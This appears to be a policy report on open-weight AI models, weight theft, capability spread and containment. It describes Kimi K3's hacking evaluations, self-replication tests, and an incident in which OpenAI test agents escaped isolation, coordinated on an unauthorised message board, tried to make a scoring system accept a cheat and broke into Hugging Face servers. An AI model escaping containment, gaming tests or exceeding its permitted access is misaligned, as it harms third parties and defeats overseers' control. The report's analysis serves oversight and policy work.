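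Kimi K3 was closer to the best closed models in general ability than in hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the weights, reports a score of 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, compared with 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is wider on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where Kimi K3 scores 23.4%, Fable 5 28.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%. Moonshot compiled these comparisons itself, running some of the tests and taking other scores from elsewhere. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked Kimi K3 fourth in the world. A Semafor column, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, summed up the early technical verdict as "meh" and argued that developers can easily cheat on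 such tests.

Developers' safeguards may also explain some of the closed models' lower scores on Moonshot's own coding test. The test has 80 tasks, some of them about security. According to Moonshot's notes, Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to a fallback model, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten.

Until Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the Chinese government could have told it to withhold them, much as the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June. The British and American institutes could only test the model and publish their findings, since Moonshot was outside their governments' jurisdiction. They did this quickly by past standards. According to a former US diplomat writing in Just Security, CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. After 27 July, no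 government could require Moonshot to add the missing safeguards to every copy, cut off a user who ran the model privately, or withdraw the model, because Moonshot could no longer do any of these things.

New findings about the model therefore arrived too late to affect its release. On 7 August, eleven days after Moonshot published the weights, Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reported a claim by the US firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment made by the UK institute. Unlike some American models after similar escapes, it had not tried to break into other organisations. The firm's chief executive said the publicly available model lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model".

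Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October that the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified the result, and the filtered model still did better than Kimi K3. The filtering probably limited how much hacking ability the new release would add, but it did not affect the ability already available in Kimi K3.

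### The letter for open weights and Amodei's reply

On Friday 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, dozens of technology companies urged the US government not to restrict open models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reports that the signatories included OpenAI, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella. Their letter argued that open systems make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards.

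Anthropic did not sign. On the Monday its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he thought they carried greater risks of enabling cyber and biological attacks, because they are difficult to apply guardrails to or monitor. He called for mandatory safety tests of all models, open and closed, before release, as well as strong controls on chips and action against Chinese companies that allegedly misused US models.

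Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of trying to hamper Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run downloaded models. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they are not evidence of which side is right.

The case for open weights is strong for most models. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which an API does not usually allow, and UK AISI says some of its safety research depends on this. Smaller companies can avoid the fees that the largest laboratories charge. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would do most harm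 to firms that cannot afford those fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones.

Amodei's disagreement with the letter is partly about two different activities, developing safeguards and using them. Open weights do make it easier for outsiders to find faults and develop fixes. But a fix protects the public only when people install it, and someone planning an attack has no reason to do so. The letter's claim is therefore convincing about research, but much less so about the use of safeguards on released models.

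Amodei's proposal leaves open the difficult question of what should happen when a model fails its test. If a closed model fails, the regulator can let the developer release it with stronger filters and tighter monitoring, and can order changes later. An open-weight model has to pass without these safeguards. If the developer cannot make the weights safe enough, the regulator must either forbid their release or accept the risk. If failing a mandatory test had real consequences, the rules would therefore block the release of some open-weight models, though not the whole category. Tests without consequences would still give defenders a warning, as the Kimi K3 assessment did.

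Even a pass would have to be treated with caution. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This uncertainty is more serious for open weights because the developer cannot correct a mistaken pass once the weights are public.

The Semafor columnist takes a third position, that banning Chinese open models would be futile and governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can download powerful models without guardrails. He is probably right that a ban could not remove Kimi K3 from private computers. But restricting a model before its release could still work if the developer is within the government's jurisdiction. He also judged that current Chinese open models did not appear capable of much damage, which is a claim about how much risk a release adds.

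### How much risk a release adds

Many defenders of open weights focus on marginal risk. They argue that keeping a model closed protects nobody if it tells people only what they could find in a library or get from another model. Zhang traces the concept of marginal risk to work by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024. Toh and Jain note that the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded the same year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor risks and act on them as models improved.

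The principle is still sound. A regulator that ignores what is already available will burden harmless releases and may overlook the few that change something. But the answer depends heavily on which models a release is compared with, as Kimi K3 shows. Compared with the leading US models, it appears to add little to the risk of cyberattacks, scoring 32.2% on ExploitBench against their 76.2%. However, the institutes had switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public gets versions with those safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get round them may find a weaker model more useful if it carries out requests that the stronger one refuses.

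Such an attacker might otherwise have used GLM-5.2, which was already open. Kimi K3 scored about eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further through the simulated attack. That is a real increase in ability, but nobody has shown how many additional attacks it would lead to. A low price can also add to the risk. UK AISI calculated that one run through the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

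The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models it tested in 2025 performed like closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was 4 to 7 months. The institute compared models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. The estimate covers only computer security, and the institute warns that it does not predict whether open models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. Still, a smaller gap means that a developer's safeguards limit access to a new ability for less time before an open model offers something similar.

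Developers now use Kimi K3 as a baseline in safety tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which ten people used a model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with the models' names hidden, for a task related to reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The Kimi K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, which the report counts as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. But eight people in the Kimi K3 group and nine in the Beam group scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. With so few people, that participant's skill or luck could easily explain the difference. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another family of open models, also includes Kimi K3 as a reference in its safety tests.

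Using a released model as the baseline is reasonable for a single decision, since nobody can make Kimi K3 unavailable again. Over a series of decisions, however, it can lead to the build-up of small risks that Bengio and colleagues warn about, because each developer may compare its model only with the one released before it.

Tse and colleagues propose basing precautions on how an open model compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most demanding tests, outside audits and continued monitoring. Those at the same level would get standard evaluations, and those well below would need only light measures. This saves effort on weak models, but it has a similar flaw. When closed models improve rapidly, an open model can fall well below them without becoming less dangerous. On the July hacking tests, Kimi K3 would arguably have qualified for light measures,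 although it could sometimes complete an entire attack on a simulated company network.

The same framework offers part of the remedy. Under it, an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and developers should regularly review the combined effect of successive releases. A regulator could apply both ideas by setting some limits in absolute terms, such as how much a model helps a novice with a particular pathogen, and measuring every new release against them. A developer whose model exceeded such a limit could not justify publishing the weights merely by showing that a recently released model was nearly as dangerous.

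## Stolen weights and models that copy themselves

When Moonshot published Kimi K3, governments knew which model was available, who had released it and when. After a theft, they may know none of this. The thief has no reason to announce the theft, and the developer may not notice it, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

### How theft differs from release

Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone at once, whereas a theft gives them to a single holder who may want to keep them private. An intelligence service has good reason not to share stolen weights with rivals, and a criminal group that sells copies would lose its customers if anyone could download them for free. While the weights stay secret, limits on public access still protect against someone with no link to the thief who wants help making a pathogen. Those limits would not protect against that person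 if the developer had published the weights.

A theft can be worse than a release in other ways. A developer that plans to publish a model can filter its training data, test what it can do after tampering, and warn defenders. A thief may take the model before the developer has done any of this, or take a research version that the developer never meant outsiders to use.

The rules also bind a developer whose model is stolen, but not the thief. If a foreign state steals a model during a regulator's 30-day review, the review can no longer keep the model from that state, but the regulator still controls whether everyone else gets it. The developer may object that the review now holds back only the company that obeys the law. The regulator should ask who would gain access if it gave permission today, which may still be almost everybody.

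### What a regulator can do after a theft

If a foreign state keeps the copy, the regulator will almost certainly not get it back. The state will probably deny having it, no court can compel the state's intelligence service to hand it over, and nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted. The regulator can still finish its tests, and should add a test of what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Those results are most useful to people defending the networks the state is likely to attack.

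Other parts of government can threaten sanctions or retaliation, but a threat is most useful before the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Participants gave their highest score for importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, but it makes sense because a government has few remedies once another state has the weights.

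If criminals sell the copy, much depends on how quickly the police act. At first the sellers may hold the only stolen copies, and they have a commercial reason to keep the number small. Investigators can follow payments, seize servers and make arrests. But each sale adds a holder who can resell the file, so an event that was difficult to reverse in the first week may be irreversible by the second month. Many buyers would lack the hardware to run a large model and would pay someone else to run it. Such a service needs an operator, a host and a way to take payments, so the authorities can try to close it like any other illegal business.

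If someone posts the stolen copy publicly, the effects resemble those of a release that nobody prepared for. The review can no longer keep the model from anyone determined to get it. It may still keep the model from casual users, because lawful hosting companies should refuse to offer a stolen model, whereas many were free to offer Kimi K3. The regulator should weigh that benefit against the needs of defenders, who may want the developer's hosted version to find the same software flaws that attackers are looking for with the stolen one. The regulator could give defenders early access and keep the model closed to the general public.

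The regulator often won't know which of these things has happened, and one can lead to another. A buyer may post the weights online out of spite, or a second thief may steal them from the first. It is sensible to keep limits on public access until there is evidence that the weights are public, while defenders prepare as if they soon will be.

### The record of thefts and lesser breaches

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That had not clearly changed by the following autumn, when Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report, that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. Those few may include incidents such as the LLaMA leak, but no developer of a leading closed model appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights.

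This is weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because the public record would look the same if a state had stolen a model and kept quiet. Alper was reporting on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of how the companies protect them. His request suggests that even a well-placed legislator did not have a full account.

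Press reports sometimes describe breaches less serious than stolen weights as leaks of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and offered it to about 40 companies to help them strengthen their security. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

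Nothing in that account suggests that the group had the weights. The two kinds of breach differ in whether the developer can end the outsiders' use by closing an account or switching off a server. Anthropic apparently could, so the Mythos breach was a broken access limit that the company could repair. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept using the model even after Anthropic closed every account.

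The breach still showed how hard it is to keep a model within an approved group. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and thought a leak was nearly inevitable. He also inferred that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily an online group had done so. A regulator that approves 40 organisations should therefore count the employees and contractors who would get access through them, and require the developer to log how they use the model so that investigators can find out what an intruder did.

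Thieves may also want information about how a developer builds its models. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer over a recording device allegedly hidden in an executive meeting room. They say he wanted to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. Such information might help a competitor train a similar model sooner, but it is not a working model that the competitor could run, as stolen weights would be. The competitor would still need chips, data and time to train one, and a rule on large training runs could apply to that training.

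### Protecting weights before release

Testing a model at release comes too late to prevent an earlier theft. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares pre-release testing to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Testing before sale suits those products because the main danger is to the people who buy and use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals its developer did not intend.

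METR also points out that training is much less reversible than deployment. A developer can stop outsiders from misusing a model through its API by withdrawing it, but if the developer stops training, the weights it has already produced can still be stolen. A legal duty to secure the weights should therefore begin during training.

METR proposes measures that start before a model is released. Developers would forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building models that their precautions cannot handle, and test for dangerous abilities before employees begin using the model widely. They would secure their existing weights before training more powerful models and monitor use inside the company. They would also tell the public how they make these decisions, and whistleblowers would have stronger protection. METR regards tests at release as probably necessary but not sufficient.

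The argument about timing is convincing, but earlier testing does not itself stop a thief. It mainly helps by showing how much protection a model needs while there is still time to provide it. Publishing the results can weaken security because, as METR acknowledges, a secret model is somewhat safer from theft. A developer could avoid much of this conflict by reporting dangerous abilities confidentially to a regulator and publishing only its general policy.

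A law that requires security must also specify how much. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, proposed the best-known scale. Each of its five levels describes the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
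| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the target is a top priority |

A law can refer to a level instead of prescribing particular equipment, which would soon go out of date. The right level depends on who would want the model and what they could do with it. Level 3 might be enough for a model that would mainly interest fraudsters, but not for one that a major intelligence service badly wanted. The scale has a weakness for legal purposes, because its levels depend on what attackers can do. AI is making attackers more capable, so a company could fall to a lower level without changing anything.

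The ten most important priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected two years later included hardware that protects weights while a model is running, a tamper-proof module for storing them, and methods for auditing the security of AI companies. If experts still want those audit methods developed, a regulator will find it hard to check a company's claim to have reached a high level of security. Some of the group work for Irregular, a security company that sells audits and testing, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check for such bias. The commercial interest is a reason to compare prices before adopting a particular audit, but it does not weaken the case for having one.

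At least one developer has made its own commitments stricter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is tightening access to model weights, isolating test environments more strictly and testing its defences continuously. OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or certain kinds of training. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI made these promises about its own conduct after a serious failure. A regulator could turn them into a useful legal duty by requiring outside tests and penalising failure to keep them.

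### Models that copy themselves

If a person or organisation steals a model's weights, the authorities can try to find the thief, but if the model copies itself out (self-exfiltration), there may be nobody to find. Most AI law is written for systems that somebody develops, sells or operates, and relies on that person or company responding to an order or a fine. A copy running on its own has no assets to seize or licence to revoke. The original developer may be liable for letting it escape, but fining the developer would not restore its control over the copy.

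A model running without an operator would still need computers, and unless it had broken into them, a company would be renting them out. A government could order such companies to act even if they did not know whom they were serving. This could work for a model with copies in a few commercial data centres, but much less well for one that could break into poorly protected machines in many countries. If a criminal group found a copy and began running it for profit, the model would have an operator again, and the law would treat the case as an ordinary theft.

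No leading model is publicly known to have escaped in this way. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on its tests of self-replication skills had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests took place in simplified environments, and the institute judged that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

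The rise is more informative than the final figure, because a model could do well on simplified tasks and still fail at the one difficult step that a real escape depends on. But the institute was judging models available in 2025, and events the following summer showed how far newer models could get outside a test environment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It ran them as agents, which are programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents got round these restrictions from 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

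The agents appear to have been trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these went looking for solutions elsewhere. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged information on an unauthorised message board. It also found that the agents discovered a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and refused to take part, but many others carried on.

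OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several missed warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July, twelve days after agents first regained internet access. A company that can take that long to notice its own agents attacking another business could easily miss someone quietly copying a file.

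OpenAI's accounts of the intrusion and its response do not mention any model weights leaving the company or rule it out. The possibility is worth considering because on 19 July agents gained full administrative control of a research cluster at OpenAI and reached credentials for other internal systems. The company later moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These are sensible precautions after any serious breach and do not imply that anyone or anything had taken the weights.

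There is no public evidence that weights left OpenAI, and no published independent confirmation that they did not. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they were studying how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the events of 19 July. According to The Record, Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to analyse the attack, found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

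On the evidence available, this was an escape from a test environment but not self-exfiltration. The agents sent commands to other organisations' computers, but the models producing those commands seem to have stayed on hardware that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the main family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family. OpenAI was cooperative and had full access to its own systems, yet it needed several extra days to find every version in use, which suggests how hard the task would be for an outside authority.

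The incident supports METR's argument about timing unusually well. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law triggered by release would not have applied to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules might not cover it either. OpenAI found that the monitoring it later introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have had this monitoring in place if it had treated internal tests as cautiously as a public service.

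The incident also complicates the advice to test earlier. The agents escaped during a test meant to find out what safeguards the models would need, and the test was dangerous partly because OpenAI had switched safeguards off to get an accurate result. A law that requires more testing inside companies should therefore set standards for containing the models being tested. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will solve the problem. If the researchers are right, developers also need to train models to stop when a task is impossible, and to watch them closely enough to intervene when they don't.

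Authorities still had a company to hold responsible. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that this was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Both measures depend on the developer's control of its model. If the agents had copied their weights to other countries, California could still have sued OpenAI, but ordering the company to shut down its model would not have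 shut down the copies.

### Last-resort countermeasures

The 2025 RAND study that Barnett cites examines three ways governments could respond if a hostile model had spread across the world's computers and nobody could remove it by ordinary means. They could set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or use specialised software to hunt down the model or compete with it for computing power.

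All three methods have serious problems. A pulse strong enough to disable computers across a continent would also damage power grids and other systems that people need to stay alive, and some shielded machines might survive. To shut down the internet, the thousands of organisations that run it in many countries would have to disconnect quickly and stay disconnected. A single copy of the model on a machine that was switched off at the time could restart the problem. Software that could defeat an advanced model might itself be hard to control. RAND's doubts about whether these methods would work are therefore at least as important as the damage the methods would do.

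A government would have reason to consider such measures only if it expected the model to cause even greater harm, and it might have to decide before knowing whether it would. Trying to switch off the internet over a false alarm could kill people by disrupting hospitals and emergency services. Officials would need reliable ways to confirm that a model had escaped, estimate how many copies existed and contact the companies whose computers it was using. Those arrangements cost little compared with the damage from any of the three options, and they would also help with a much smaller escape, when a few data centres could still cut off every copy.

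## Capabilities that spread without any copying of weights

Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, withholding its model can stop protecting anyone once other developers have trained models that do the same things. This can happen without anyone stealing or publishing the original model or breaking a law. It usually takes months, so officials may struggle to say when it happened.

One example is the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. On 26 June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that the restriction no longer mattered much. Uren took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users. But after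 the Hugging Face incident in July, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote that open-weight models had not yet reached the relevant level of ability and that OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled access to it.

On 29 September Anthropic announced that similarly capable models had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. CAISI had published an assessment of the model twelve days earlier. An official asked when the ability spread could argue for June or September, and some later measurements suggest that even September was slightly early.

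### How other developers catch up

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation every year, because researchers find better ways to prepare data, design networks and run the training. Much of what they learn is public. DeepSeek, for example, described the training of its V3 model in a technical report that any competitor could read. Even a company that keeps its methods secret helps its rivals when it announces a new ability, because they then know it can be achieved.

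Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a shortcut to gaining capabilities. The developer doesn't need the other model's weights, so security measures that stop thieves from copying them don't prevent distillation.

These routes work together, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed to a particular model. A distilled model is as hard to take back as a published method, since it keeps working after its developer loses access to the original. The rule still fully controls the first developer's model, but holding that model back gradually stops keeping the capability from others.

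### Measuring the lag

The usual measure of this spread is the lag, the number of months before an open-weight model performs as well as the best closed model once did. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous rule,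 and the lag would be six months if the open model's score had to be higher outright.

The researchers also found that the best open model was on average 8 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its own estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers target the public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index misses them.

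The 4-month end of UK AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking comes from its short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. The 7-month end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking, so its lag there was probably more than 7 months.

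UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. When a model stalls halfway, it is also unclear whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Others have measured the lag in different ways. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder, compared models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The most recent estimate is from October, when Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed GLM-5.3 on a hacking index that Epoch AI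 built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

| Date and source | What the models had to do | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks, compared by length | 5.7 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | Many kinds of test | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| June 2026, yaroslavvb | Many kinds of test, for GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
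| July 2026, UK AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026, Barry | Tests of building attacks, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The July and October figures come from different tests, so the rise between them does not show that open models fell further behind. The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability, so an assessor should use a measurement of the capability the law is concerned with. Barry's result also qualifies Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview was about five months old when GLM-5.3 appeared, so a lag of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 may not quite have matched it.

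These figures cover only open-weight models. They describe how long past abilities took to spread and don't predict the next case. A rival's closed model can arrive much sooner. In April 2026, large advances in hacking came from both Anthropic, with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI, with GPT-5.5.

### How long a training-compute threshold lasts

Many laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can eventually produce the same capability without reaching the threshold.

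Suppose a capability first needs 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is close to the 5.0 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI gives as a speculative estimate for Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, it will be 4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ after t years. It therefore reaches a threshold L after

t = log(4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ L) ÷ log(r).

To drop below 10²⁶ the requirement has to fall 4.6-fold, and to drop below 10²⁵ it has to fall 46-fold.

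| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until below 10²⁶ FLOP | Years until below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 times | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 16 times | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The fastest and slowest rates are the ends of the range that Barnett reports from studies by Ho, Scher and others, and the rates of 6 and 16 are intermediate values. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ gains about two years at the slowest rate but only about seven months at the fastest, so how much a legislator would gain from a lower threshold depends on which rate is right.

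Two comparisons from Epoch AI's table of models show why it is hard to establish how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of that 21 months later and scored higher on the index. That implies a fall of just under 3 times a year, or somewhat more after allowing for the higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is an 86-fold fall in under seven months, which would exceed 3,000-fold in a year if it continued at the same pace.

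The second rate is not credible, because Grok 4 almost certainly used more computation than its score required. GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth as much, though both computation estimates are speculative. If Moonshot trained on the answers of American models, as US agencies allege, its figure also leaves out the computation that went into those models. Estimates of progress depend on which models researchers compare, how they guess the computation that companies keep secret, whether they count help from other models, and what they count as the same capability. Two models may have equal test scores even if only one can do the work the test is supposed to represent.

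The calculation has similar weaknesses. It assumes that the first developer used no more computation than necessary, that the rate stays constant, and that the requirement for a dangerous capability falls as fast as the average. If governments restricted large training runs or research on training methods, progress might slow. The calculation also estimates only when somebody could train the capability below the threshold, and doing so would still take data, staff and a reason to try.

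By early 2026, models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP may already have come close to the capabilities of models above that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7 were each trained with between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5. If the estimates are right, a rule based on compute alone would have covered GPT-5 and missed all three.

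### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of systematically copying the capabilities of American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 they had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, through millions of requests. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

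According to the agencies, the companies got around bans on Chinese users by buying access from grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had also taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year to improve its models' reasoning.

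Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each made similar accusations in February, and that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to do this.

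Moonshot had not responded publicly when Hamit reported the accusation. China's government had rejected similar accusations earlier, saying the country's progress came from domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

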